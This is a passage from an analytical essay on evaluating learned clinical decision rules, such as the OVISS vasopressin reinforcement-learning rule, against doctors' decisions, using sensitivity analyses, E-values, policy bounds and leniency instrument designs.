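Sepsis researchers were comparing learned rules with doctors well before target trial emulation became common in their field. In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a system trained on intensive care records to recommend doses of fluids and vasopressors every four hours. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave doses close to its recommendations. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had already criticised this kind of evidence in earlier sepsis work. It found that rules that chose doses at random, or gave no drugs at all, could produce a similar pattern. Doctors give very large doses mostly to very sick patients, so nearly any rule that recommends less will differ most from the treatment given to patients who were likely to die.

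*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most thorough attempt so far to validate a learned treatment rule with outcomes. The researchers trained the rule on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. For each of the first 120 hours after the onset of shock, it recommends whether to start vasopressin. The reward it learned to maximise combined survival to hospital discharge with changes in lactate, blood pressure, organ failure and norepinephrine dose.

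They then ran the rule on 628 further California patients and on 10,217 patients in three external datasets covering 227 other US hospitals. In the external data, the rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. The rule also tended to recommend starting it earlier, at a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five, and at a lower norepinephrine dose (0.20 instead of 0.37 µg/kg/min). Even among the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors gave it, only 14% got it in the hour the rule recommended.

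Kalimouttou and colleagues evaluated the rule in two ways. First, they made an off-policy estimate, which reweights the records to approximate care under the rule. The rule's expected reward was 31 higher than that of the doctors' decisions on the study's own reward scale (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). Second, to study mortality, they labelled each hour of each patient's stay according to whether the doctor's action matched the rule's, then used inverse probability weights to adjust for the recorded variables, including those that changed from hour to hour. The adjusted odds of death in hospital were about 19% lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91). Agreement was also associated with much lower odds of needing kidney replacement therapy (odds ratio 0.47), but was not associated with mechanical ventilation (1.00).

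This design avoids the worst of the timing errors because it labels each hour by what the doctor did in that hour, not by how the stay turned out. Kalimouttou and colleagues also tested three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, and found that agreement with them was associated with higher odds of death. This partly answers the old objection that almost any rule would look good.

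The odds ratio, however, compares hours of agreement with the rule to hours of disagreement, as the 90% against 60% comparison does for the 1,000 patients. The protocol instead compares always following the rule to current practice. Switching to the rule would change only the decisions on which it differs from current practice, so the overall benefit could be smaller than the odds ratio suggests, even if the entire association were causal.

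Whether the association is causal depends on why so many doctors did not start vasopressin when the rule would have. The data did not include the source of the infection or the timing of source control (physically removing the infection, for example by draining an abscess). A doctor who knows that a surgeon is about to drain an abscess may hold off on vasopressin because the patient should soon improve. Such patients would do better than their records suggest, which would make disagreeing with the rule look better than it was. If the surgeon has said that nothing can be done, the doctor may hold off because more drugs seem futile, and disagreeing would look worse than it was. The OVISS data don't show how common either situation was. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that confounding may have obscured the true effects. They ran several checks for it, including an E-value, which measures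 how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain away the result.

The doctors in OVISS never saw the rule's recommendations, so none of the disagreements were overrides. The study therefore doesn't show how doctors would respond to the advice or which recommendations they would refuse. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, writes in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians. She does take it to show that starting vasopressin earlier improves outcomes, but that claim is also causal and needs the same assumption about unrecorded information.

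### What later evidence says about vasopressin

The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an independent appraisal of the study, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant mortality benefit. One of them, VASST, suggested a benefit in less severe shock, which would fit a rule that starts the drug sooner. But Kalimouttou and colleagues report an interaction p-value of 0.10 for the difference by severity, so it could easily be due to chance.

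Observational studies differ on whether starting vasopressin early helps. White (2024) found lower hospital mortality among patients who received it early. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, reviews an analysis by Sacha and colleagues of 1,409 patients from MIMIC-IV and eICU, two of the three external databases in OVISS. Patients who started vasopressin when their norepinephrine dose was 28 µg/min had nearly twice the odds of death of those who started at 9 µg/min, but the time since the onset of shock made no significant difference after adjustment for severity. Rimawi concludes that how sick the patient is matters more than how long the patient has been in shock.

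A high norepinephrine dose at the start of vasopressin can mean that the patient was very sick, that the doctor waited while the dose climbed, or, often, both. Adjusting for the dose may therefore remove the harm done by waiting from the estimate, but leaving it out may attribute harm from the illness to the delay. Cloning patients at a shared time zero would help, because the analyst must then specify what each patient was supposed to receive at each dose.

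There is also some evidence against the kidney result. Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Early adjunctive vasopressin was not associated with a lower 7-day risk...*, studied patients with cirrhosis who were on norepinephrine. They classified patients at a landmark six hours after norepinephrine began, according to whether vasopressin had started by then. This is a simpler way to align the groups than cloning. Patients who got vasopressin early were no less likely to need kidney replacement therapy within a week. Cirrhosis is a special case, so this doesn't directly contradict OVISS.

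Most of these studies use the same data. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) emulates a trial of adding vasopressin or epinephrine to norepinephrine, and it also derives its results in MIMIC-IV and tests them in eICU. When several teams reach the same answer from databases that lack the same information, they may all be repeating the same bias.

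VASSPR could do better because the calendar decides each hospital's threshold, so the source of infection should be similar in both groups. Its researchers record the source anyway and adjust for it. The OVISS rule and doctors start vasopressin at different median norepinephrine doses, and both medians lie between VASSPR's two thresholds, so the trial bears on their main disagreement. It doesn't test the learned rule itself. With about 2,050 patients, Peltan and colleagues expected 80% power to detect a fall in 28-day mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%, so the trial could miss a smaller benefit.

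*Septischer Schock* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, November 2026) reported that earlier vasopressin does not lower mortality in septic shock. This counts against the simplest reading of OVISS, that starting vasopressin sooner saves lives. The OVISS rule could still be useful if it picks out the patients who benefit, since it also uses lactate, organ failure and time since shock began. But there would then be less reason to believe that the 0.81 reflects the drug's effect.

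### How well emulations match real trials

The best general evidence on the method comes from Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2023), who emulated 32 randomised drug trials using insurance claims. The correlation between the emulated and randomised results was 0.82 overall, 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design they could copy closely, and 0.53 for the other 16. They made that split after seeing the results, so it deserves some caution, but the pattern is what we would expect if careful design removes much of the error.

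We can't assume the 0.93 holds for records of people overruling an AI. When doctors consider two drugs roughly interchangeable, their choice reveals little about the patient, and an emulation has a good chance of succeeding. But a doctor who departs from a recommendation has often noticed something specific to that patient. The 32 comparisons also concern average effects in whole trial populations, and a method can estimate those correctly while being wrong about the minority of patients whose doctors deviated.

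In 2025, Cashin and colleagues also published a reporting standard for such studies in *JAMA*, called TARGET (Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial). They ask researchers to identify the study as an emulation, describe the target trial's protocol and explain how each part maps onto the data. Researchers must also state the assumptions behind a causal interpretation and report how sensitive the results are to them.

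*Online Resource 1. STROBE and TARGET Checklist*, which accompanies a clone-censor-weight study of when to start vasopressin, states in its generalisability entry that the results apply only to timing among patients who received the drug. A reader evaluating the OVISS rule would need to know this, because 69% of patients in the external data never received vasopressin.

Disclosing an assumption makes it easier to challenge but no more likely to be true. Yang and colleagues want researchers to also decide what role the evidence can play, and one of the options is "unsuitable for causal interpretation." They would consider stopping if the data systematically lack key confounders or if there is no meaningful time zero. By that standard, many collections of override records would support little more than a description of what clinicians did.

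### Filling in the record from notes

A doctor's free-text notes may contain some private information that the coded fields leave out, such as frailty, the goals of care or a contraindication, and a language model could find it. Fujita and Hattori (2026), in *Information Set Emulation*, argue that an emulation should copy the information available before treatment as well as the trial's protocol. Two studies could have the same strategies, time zero and outcome, and still differ greatly in how much information they have about why doctors chose as they did.

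They can also make the analysis worse. A frailty score taken from a discharge summary may look like a baseline measurement but partly reflect how the patient fared in hospital. Adjusting for it would bring information about the outcome into the comparison. Fujita and Hattori therefore distinguish four times for each piece of information: when the clinical fact was true, when someone measured it, when someone recorded it and when it became available to the person deciding. A note written on Tuesday may describe Monday's symptoms, and the result of a blood sample taken before treatment may not arrive until afterwards.

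Fujita and Hattori propose giving each extracted feature a "causal certificate" that lists its source, its timing and its proposed role in the analysis. If a feature might be a consequence of treatment, the analyst keeps it out of the main estimate and reports separately how much the answer could change. They have tested this only on synthetic data, so we don't yet know how well it works on real notes. They also accept that some clinical judgement is tacit and that no extraction method can recover evidence missing from both the record and the protocol. For example, if a patient mentions stopping their tablets and the doctor doesn't write it down, the language model can't extract that information from the notes.

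## How strong would the private information have to be to reverse the verdict?

Even a flawless emulation cannot distinguish Case A, where the 200 overridden patients had an unrecorded contraindication, from Case B, where their doctors worried needlessly about frailty. But an analyst can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how much the doctors would have to know for their overrides to be right. If they would need something close to a decisive fact about each patient, the outcomes count against them, but if a modest hunch would be enough, the outcomes are weak evidence either way.

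### What the data allow without assumptions

If none of the 200 overridden patients would have done well on the treatment, always following the AI would give the 720 good outcomes among the treated patients, or 72%. If all 200 would have, it would give 920, or 92%. The doctors' actual decisions gave good outcomes in 84% of patients, so the AI's advantage over the doctors is between −12 and +8 percentage points.

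These bounds include zero, so they don't settle who was right, but they do rule out some claims, such as that banning overrides would raise the success rate by 10 points. The range is 20 points wide because the doctors deviated for 20% of the patients. If they had overridden the advice for only 20 patients in 1,000, the range would be 2 points wide, and the hospital would have little to gain or lose from a ban.

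The bounds on the model's ranking are much wider, because nobody saw how the 800 treated patients would have done without the treatment. Treating nobody could give anything from 12% to 92%, so treating everybody could be anywhere from 20 points worse to 80 points better. With two actions, a yes-or-no outcome and no assumptions, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero. So without further assumptions, records like these can't show that the model's preferred action is better on average.

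### The break-even point

Of the 200 patients, 60% did well without the treatment. The overrides therefore helped on average if fewer than 60% would have done well with it, did harm if more would have, and made no difference if exactly 60% would have.

The comparison is easier to carry over to other methods if it is expressed in odds, meaning the number of patients who do well divided by the number who don't. The treated patients' odds of doing well were 9 (720 to 80). At break-even, the overridden patients' odds on the same treatment would be 1.5 (120 to 80), so the treated patients' odds would be six times as high. They are 13.5 times as high in Case A and 2.25 times as high in Case B.

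We can see what a factor of six requires by viewing the doctors' decisions as a diagnostic test for patients who would do badly on the treatment. At break-even, the doctors withheld the treatment from 80 of the 160 patients who would have done badly on it (50%) and from 120 of the 840 who would have done well (14%). If their private information had been worthless, they would have withheld it from 20% of each group. So the doctors would have to be fairly good at identifying which patients with identical charts would do badly, though they could still miss half of them.

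The break-even ratio also has a margin of error. With only 200 overrides, the 95% confidence interval for the 60% runs from about 53% to 67%, which puts the ratio between about 4.5 and 8.

### Ways of limiting the private information

Researchers express the same idea on several scales. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, limit how far the unseen outcomes may differ from the seen ones. For cases with record x, they define

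δ(x) = P(Y(1) = 1 | not selected, x) − P(Y(1) = 1 | selected, x)

where Y(1) is the outcome that follows selection, such as default after a loan or recovery after a treatment. The analyst then chooses a lower and an upper limit for δ(x). Setting both to zero amounts to assuming no unmeasured confounding, and letting δ(x) take any possible value gives the assumption-free bounds. For the 1,000 patients, δ is −30 percentage points at break-even.

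Rambachan and colleagues studied 372,346 loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank funded about a third of them and could see defaults only among those. A credit score predicted default less accurately for applicants with below-median incomes than for the rest. Rambachan and colleagues calculated that this disparity could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded applicants with the same record. They call this ratio the breakdown level, and someone who knows the loan market can judge whether a difference that large is believable.

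The marginal sensitivity model limits the decision instead. It says how much private information may shift the odds that a patient gets the treatment. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, write it as

1/Λ ≤ [e(x,u) ÷ (1 − e(x,u))] ÷ [e(x) ÷ (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ

Here e(x) is the chance of treatment for someone with record x, and e(x,u) is the chance for someone who also has private information u. Private information has no influence on the decision if Λ is 1, and can at most double or halve the odds of treatment if Λ is 2.

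To apply this to the 1,000 patients, we can let u be the outcome each patient would have on the treatment, which is enough according to *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024). The odds of treatment are 4 (800 to 200) across all the patients. At break-even, the odds are 1 (80 to 80) for the 160 who would do badly on the treatment. That is a quarter of the overall odds, so Λ is 4. Rosenbaum's sensitivity model compares two patients with the same record with each other, instead of comparing each with the average. Its parameter, Γ, is 6 at break-even, the same as the odds ratio above.

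| | Case B | Break-even | Case A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden patients who would have done well on the treatment | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Difference from treated patients, δ | −10 points | −30 points | −50 points |
| Odds ratio, equal to Rosenbaum's Γ | 2.25 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Marginal sensitivity parameter, Λ | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| AI's advantage over the doctors | +4 points | 0 | −4 points |

Rambachan and colleagues prefer limits on outcomes because it is hard to say how strongly unrecorded facts influenced the judges, doctors or managers who made past decisions. A threshold means little without its scale. Here, a Λ of 4 and a Γ of 6 describe the same 200 patients, although they sound like different amounts of private information.

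### The E-value of the vasopressin rule

The OVISS study used a third measure, the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked, at least, to both the decision and the outcome to explain away an association completely.

Suppose a hidden factor multiplies the risk of death by a, and is b times as common in one group as in the other. It can distort the risk ratio between the groups by at most

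a × b ÷ (a + b − 1)

To get the E-value, set a and b to the same number, E, and require the distortion to equal the observed risk ratio, RR. This gives E² ÷ (2E − 1) = RR, and solving for E gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The formula needs a ratio above 1, so the analyst first inverts a protective one.

The OVISS odds ratio for death, 0.81, becomes 1.235 when inverted. An odds ratio exaggerates the risk ratio when the outcome is common, and 28% to 43% of patients in the external datasets died in hospital. The usual correction is to take the square root, which gives a risk ratio of about 1.11. The E-value is then 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11), or 1.46, which matches the figure Kalimouttou and colleagues report. Without the square root, the E-value would have been 1.77, making the result look more robust than it is.

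The end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect is 0.91, and the same calculation for that value gives about 1.27. A hidden factor with both links at that strength could be enough to make the interval include no effect.

Kalimouttou and colleagues say the required factor would have to raise both adherence to the rule and mortality by more than 45%. The size is right, but the direction is wrong, because a factor that raised both would make adherence look harmful. To create a false benefit, the factor would have to raise the risk of death and be more common where doctors did not follow the rule, or lower the risk and be more common where they did.

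The two links don't have to be equally strong. Suppose an infection that surgeons cannot drain doubles the risk of death. If a third of the cases where doctors disagreed with the rule had the infection, and a fifth of those where they agreed, the infection would produce a risk ratio of 1.11 and account for the whole association.

### What the other checks in OVISS can detect

Kalimouttou and colleagues also ran two falsification tests, often called negative controls, which look for an association where there should be none. One tested whether agreement with the rule predicted an outcome the treatment cannot affect, namely whether death fell in an odd or an even block of time. An association would mean that the groups differed in some other way. There was no clear association (odds ratio 1.17, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.44).

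This test is very weak. A negative control outcome reveals a hidden factor only if that factor influences it, and there is no reason to think an undrained abscess makes a patient more likely to die in an odd-numbered hour than an even one. The study would probably have passed no matter how much private information the doctors were using.

The other test replaced the learned rule with one that starts vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock in every patient. Agreement with this rule had no clear association with mortality (1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). This test is more informative, because agreement with the two-hour rule also depends on what doctors know about their patients. But the bias can be present for one rule and absent for another. It is also doubtful that the two-hour rule should have no effect, because if starting vasopressin earlier saves lives, starting it at two hours ought to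 save some.

The study's three simple rules were associated with higher odds of death, which offers another rough check. Either the rules are harmful or the adjustment left some confounding by indication, and the data don't show which.

In another check, Kalimouttou and colleagues added hospital and intensive care unit characteristics to their analysis of the Pittsburgh data, and the odds ratio was 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01. The association was similar among patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin, but they found none among patients for whom the rule never recommended it, or among those whose doctors had already started it within 12 hours.

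They also changed the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. A reward a day away keeps 79% of its weight at the original setting of 0.99 per hour and 29% at 0.95. At 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and its interval included no effect (0.79 to 1.11). The association with mortality also lost statistical significance when they grouped the data into two-hour blocks, and when they weighted every component of the reward equally.

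Losing significance doesn't mean the association was false, and these changes test the design of the rule more than they test for private information. Still, if the finding depends on whether the analyst uses one-hour or two-hour blocks, a small amount of confounding could overturn it.

### Could a doctor know that much?

For the 1,000 patients, the hidden information would have to be very strong. Patients who went without the treatment were four times as likely to do badly (40% against 10%), which gives an E-value of about 7.5.

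A single moderate factor would fall far short of reversing the verdict. In one of their bail simulations, Jung and colleagues considered a hidden factor that could triple both a defendant's odds of facing bail and the odds of missing court. Suppose half of the 1,000 patients had a comparable factor that tripled the odds of an override and cut the odds of doing well on the treatment to a third. About 87% of the overridden patients would still have done well on the treatment, far above the break-even figure of 60%. To justify the overrides, the doctors would need either a lot of such information or something close to decisive. That could be a contraindication, but probably not a general impression of frailty.

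It would take much weaker private information to overturn the OVISS result. One example is the decision to move a patient to comfort care, which earlier work on sepsis records found hard to separate from ordinary treatment. Such patients nearly always die, while overall mortality in these data is around 40%. If they made up about 7% of the disagreements with the rule and none of the agreements, that alone would produce a risk ratio of 1.11. We don't know that this happened, and the calculation is rough because OVISS compared hours, not whole patients. But private information this strong comes up every day in intensive care, so an E-value of 1.46 gives little protection against confounding.

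An E-value is used only to judge whether confounding could have created the association, but confounding could also have hidden part of a real effect.

### Is the sensitivity parameter arbitrary?

A sceptic could object that these methods shift the guesswork to the choice of Λ without reducing it. Someone who dislikes a result can set Λ to 10, someone who likes it can set Λ to 1.2, and the outcomes are compatible with both. Reporting the break-even value avoids choosing Λ in advance, but someone still has to judge whether a break-even value of 4 is large.

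The usual reply is to compare Λ with the influence of recorded characteristics. Jin and colleagues leave out each recorded characteristic in turn and measure how much the estimated odds of treatment change. If leaving out lactate changed the odds by a factor of 1.5 at most, a Λ of 4 would require private information with much more influence on treatment than lactate. Clinicians know how much lactate matters, so the comparison gives the two sides something concrete to argue about.

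This yardstick works less well when the record contains few variables. Jung and colleagues tested an older method of sensitivity analysis on their synthetic bail data, including a version that recorded only the defendant's age. They let the hidden factor double, and then triple, the odds of bail and of missing court. The resulting ranges often did not contain the true value, and they were about as wide when the analyst could see only age as when gender and previous missed appearances were also visible. An analyst who had only age could have calibrated the hidden factor only against age, even though nearly everything the judges relied on was missing from the record.

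Jung and colleagues' own method assigns probabilities to many possible strengths of the hidden factor, rather than fixing one, and uses the data to rule out those that fit badly. Its ranges contained the truth in all three synthetic datasets and were wider when more was hidden. In the real bail data, judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13% of all defendants missed court. Even after allowing for hidden factors, the method found rules that would release more people and have fewer of them miss court. This is encouraging for the algorithm, but the extra precision has to come from the method's assumptions about how hidden factors work.

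Calibrating overrides by the average influence of recorded characteristics could also badly understate the importance of a rare but decisive fact. Lactate has a small influence on nearly everyone's treatment, whereas a contraindication decides treatment for a few people. If u stands for the contraindication in Case A, no finite Λ can describe its influence, because it reduced the odds of treatment to zero. The table gives Case A a Λ of 6 only because u there stands for the outcome on the treatment, and 40% of those patients would have done well on it anyway.

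Outside evidence can provide a better benchmark for Λ. In a US study of job training, a lottery decided who was eligible, so Jin and colleagues had separate bounds on the effect of training. They chose the smallest Λ at which their lower bound was no higher than the lottery's. Few hospitals have such a lottery, and one that did could use it to study the overrides directly.

I think the objection is right about Λ in general but too pessimistic about particular cases. For the vasopressin rule, the threshold is so low that precise calibration hardly matters.

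### Comparing two policies directly

If the question is which of two policies is better, the range of possible answers can also shrink without any new assumption about private information. Guerdan and colleagues use the fact that two policies get the same outcome wherever they make the same decision, even if nobody has seen that outcome.

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications. The loan officer and the AI would both approve 500 and both refuse 300. The officer alone would approve another 100, and the AI alone the remaining 100. The bank followed the officer, so it doesn't know whether the 400 applicants the officer refused would have repaid. If an analyst calculates the possible accuracy of each policy separately, each range is 40 percentage points wide, and the difference between them can vary by 80 points. But the 300 applicants whom both would refuse add the same number of correct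 decisions to both policies, so they don't affect the difference. The only remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 whom the AI alone would approve, and the difference can vary by just 20 points.

In their synthetic data, cancelling the terms common to both policies let Guerdan and colleagues confirm, up to a Λ of 2.3, that the policies differ in the share of true positives they catch. Separate ranges for each policy stopped being conclusive at 1.4. The gain depends on the measure, and there is none for positive predictive value (the share of selected cases that turn out positive), because the data already reveal the only term the two policies have in common.

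Guerdan and colleagues also used a synthetic version of real health records to compare two ways of enrolling patients in a care programme. In one, doctors decided with the help of a risk score, and in the other, the score alone determined enrolment. Under a limit on confounding, the score alone did worse at leaving out the right patients in every subgroup except White patients under 65. With separate ranges, the comparison was conclusive only for patients aged 65 and over. They caution that this is an illustration and not a verdict on the programme. They had kept all the enrolled patients but only a sample of the others, because the ranges would have been too wide to be useful at the original enrolment rate of about 1%.

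Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, apply a similar idea to the choice between algorithms. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other algorithm improves on its accuracy for either of two groups, or on its fairness, without doing worse on another of these measures. They measure fairness by how equally the groups receive a decision. They can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are, when the data show that the current algorithm is not on the frontier.

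Suppose a bank has outcomes for 900 of 1,000 applicants with the same record, and 800 of those 900 repaid. Approving everyone with that record is correct at least 800 times, even if all 100 missing applicants would have defaulted, while refusing everyone is correct at most 200 times. The paper is a preliminary draft without an empirical application, and it compares algorithms that use only the record. Its method could show that a hospital has chosen a poor model, but not that a better model would beat doctors who know things the record leaves out.

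### Choosing a policy for the worst case

Jin and colleagues look for the policy with the best result in the worst case that a given Λ allows. Standard methods instead maximize the expected result, assuming no unmeasured confounding.

For the 1,000 patients, the worst case is easy to calculate. Among the treated patients, 10% did badly, and Λ limits the share of overridden patients who would do badly on the treatment to at most Λ times that. For values of Λ up to 9, always following the AI therefore gives a success rate of at least

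92% − 2% × Λ

With a Λ of 1, this is the 90% that the emulation predicted. It falls to 88% with a Λ of 2 and to 84%, the same as under the doctors, with a Λ of 4. A hospital that wanted to be sure of doing no worse would ban overrides only if it could argue that Λ is below 4.

The Λ needed to reverse the verdict depends heavily on how tightly an analyst converts Λ into a range. The conversion in Guerdan and colleagues' paper, applied to the share of patients who do well, guarantees only that this share is at least 90% ÷ Λ among the overridden patients. With that bound, the verdict could already flip at a Λ of 1.5. Jin and colleagues similarly criticise an earlier method for robust policy learning because its loose bounds led to overly cautious policies, and they derive exact worst-case values instead.

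Jin and colleagues' applications show how much the choice of policy can depend on Λ. In the job training data, the standard method would train nearly everyone, while the robust method became more selective as Λ rose and favoured people with more education but lower past earnings. In data on Head Start, a US preschool programme, the standard method would enrol no children, while the robust method gave priority to children from poorer families whose mothers had less education. Jin and colleagues point out that this fits the programme's mission, but it doesn't show that these children would benefit most.

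They also consider letting people keep choosing for themselves when the bounds are too wide to justify assigning them to a treatment, because their choices may draw on information that the policymaker lacks. Similarly, a hospital that cannot tell whether Λ is above or below 4 could keep showing the recommendation and let doctors override it.

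## Can differences between decision-makers reveal who was right?

A sensitivity analysis still requires someone to judge how much the doctors knew. Differences between doctors can sometimes replace that judgment with data. If patients are assigned to doctors at random, and some doctors override the AI less often than others, then some patients get the recommended treatment from one doctor when another would have overridden it. Their outcomes can substitute for those missing from the 1,000-patient example. The assigned doctor is then an instrument, meaning a source of variation that changes the decision, is unrelated to the patient's prospects, and affects the outcome only through the decision.

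### Two doctors and a coin

Suppose a hospital tosses a coin to assign each patient with record X to one of two doctors, until each doctor has seen 1,000. Dr Price overrides the AI for 20% of Price's patients, and 84% of Price's 1,000 patients do well, as before. Dr Quinn never overrides the AI. Because the assignment was random, about 200 of Quinn's patients also have whatever led Price to override, but Quinn follows the AI and treats them.

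Quinn's patients therefore do as well as all patients would if the hospital banned overrides. 80% of them do well in Case A (the unrecorded contraindication) and 88% in Case B (the needless worry about frailty). The analyst doesn't need to know for which of Quinn's patients Price would have made an override.

The two doctors treat 80% of patients in the same way, so the whole difference between their results comes from the other 20%. Dividing by the difference in their override rates therefore gives the effect of each override:

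Case A: (84% − 80%) ÷ (20% − 0%) = +20 points
Case B: (84% − 88%) ÷ (20% − 0%) = −20 points

These are the true effects. Comparing Price's treated and untreated patients gives −30 points in both cases, but comparing Price with Quinn gives different results in the two cases.

Quinn's success rate doesn't show whether the model ranks the two actions correctly. For that, the hospital would need a third doctor who withheld the treatment from everyone.

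### What has to be true

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) explain the conditions for such studies in *Leniency Designs*, using patent examiners as their main example. Comparable cases have to be assigned to decision-makers at random. The US Patent Office sends each application to a unit that specialises in the technology, and only the choice of examiner within the unit is effectively random, so an analyst has to compare examiners from the same unit and period. If Quinn took the sicker patients, Quinn's lower success rate in Case A would be no evidence about Price's overrides.

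Which doctor a patient sees must also affect the outcome only through the decision under study, a condition called the exclusion restriction. Patent examiners would violate it if they also gave firms useful advice. Suppose Quinn is better than Price at spotting complications, which raises the success rate of all Quinn's patients by 4 points. In Case A, both doctors would then have a success rate of 84%, and Price's overrides would appear to have no effect. If Quinn's advantage were 8 points, Case A would look exactly like Case B. Dividing by the difference in override rates magnifies small violations. With a 20-point difference, each point of Quinn's advantage shifts the estimate by 5 points, and with a 5-point difference it shifts the estimate by 20.

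The doctors also have to differ enough in how often they override. With 1,000 patients each, the 95% confidence interval for the +20 in Case A runs from about +3 to +37 points. If Price had overridden for only 5% of patients, with the same average benefit, the interval would run from about −49 to +89.

Real studies often involve dozens of decision-makers with few cases each, and the analyst has to estimate each doctor's override rate from the doctor's own cases. If a doctor has seen ten patients, one override adds 10 points to that rate, so the rate partly reflects the private reason for that override. This pulls the estimate towards the naive comparison. As a rule of thumb, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues approximate the remaining bias by dividing the bias of the naive comparison by the expected F statistic, which measures how clearly the decision-makers differ. The naive comparison is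 off by 50 points in Case A, so an F of 10 would leave a bias of about 5 points. They recommend an estimator that leaves each case out when calculating the tendency of the person who decided it.

### When a less skilled doctor overrides more

The conditions so far would be enough if overriding had the same effect on every patient. When the effect varies, the standard analysis also assumes monotonicity, which means that if Price overrides the AI for some patient when another doctor would follow it, there is no patient for whom that doctor would override the AI and Price would follow it. This holds for Price and Quinn because Quinn never overrides, but it can easily fail for two doctors who both do.

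Suppose again that in Case A, 80% of the 800 patients without the contraindication would do well untreated. Overriding then raises the share who do well by 20 points among patients with the contraindication and lowers it by 10 points among those without it. Dr Reed, who is less skilled than Price, spots only half of the contraindications and also withholds the treatment from 200 patients who don't have one.

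| Doctor | Overrides for patients with the contraindication | Overrides for patients without it | Share of patients doing well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Price | 200 | 0 | 84% |
| Reed | 100 | 200 | 80% |

Comparing Reed with Price gives (80% − 84%) ÷ (30% − 20%), or −40 points per override, although no override in the example does more than 10 points of harm. Reed overrides the AI for 200 patients whom Price would treat, and treats 100 patients for whom Price would override the AI. In each group, Reed has 20 fewer good outcomes than Price would. The formula divides the combined shortfall of 40 good outcomes by the net difference of only 100 overrides.

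The estimate can even have the wrong sign. If patients without the contraindication did 5 points better untreated, every override by either doctor would help, but comparing Reed with Price would give −10 points. In the original example, comparing Reed with Quinn correctly gives zero, because the benefit of Reed's 100 good overrides equals the harm from the 200 bad ones.

Monotonicity amounts to assuming that all decision-makers rank cases in the same order and differ only in the cutoff they apply. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) describes it as requiring all judges to have the same skill. That assumption is awkward in a study of overrides, because such studies are usually done to learn whether some people's private judgment is better than others'.

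This problem occurs among radiologists. If they all ranked chest X-rays in the same order, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would miss it less often among the patients they cleared. But Chan found in *Selection with Skills* that radiologists with higher diagnosis rates also missed more cases. In a later version of the study, *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2019), Chan, Gentzkow and Yu estimate that skill explains 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions. They think less skilled radiologists diagnose more because they regard a missed case as worse than a false alarm. They also warn that ignoring differences in skill can make studies that use the assigned person as an instrument "highly misleading". According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, the study covered more than 4 million potential pneumonia cases, and skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation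 in missed cases.

The evidence from courts is more reassuring. Judges on a panel decide the same case, so researchers can check whether the judge who is usually stricter is stricter in every case. Henrik Sigstad studied over 2,900 panel cases from five settings, including the US Supreme Court and the Norwegian Court of Appeals. BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026) reports that the usual order of strictness broke down in up to half of the cases where judges disagreed. The resulting bias was still small because these exceptions tended to cancel out.

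Reversals between doctors can cancel out because the instrument requires only a weaker condition, average monotonicity. For every patient, the doctors who would override must have a higher average override rate than the doctors who would not. An occasional reversal between two doctors is then harmless. But even this condition can fail. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* shows how violations arise when judges differ in their preferences, prior beliefs and interpretation of evidence. Reversals also distort the estimate more when the effect of the decision varies a lot between cases. Reed's mistakes distort it so much because the patients Reed misses benefit most from an override.

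Analysts can check for some violations. In *Judging Judge Fixed Effects*, Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie (2023) propose a test of exclusion and monotonicity and apply it to pretrial detention in New York. Under monotonicity, two doctors with the same override rate must override the same patients, so with random assignment their patients should do equally well. If a doctor who overrode 20% of patients at random had a success rate of 79% while Price had 84%, the test could detect the violation. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer a test of average monotonicity but expect it to catch only gross violations.

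### Whose cases the estimate describes

An instrument reveals the effect of the decision only for cases that the decision-makers would treat differently. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call these cases compliers, and the estimate is a local average treatment effect. It contains no information about patients for whom every doctor, or no doctor, would override the AI.

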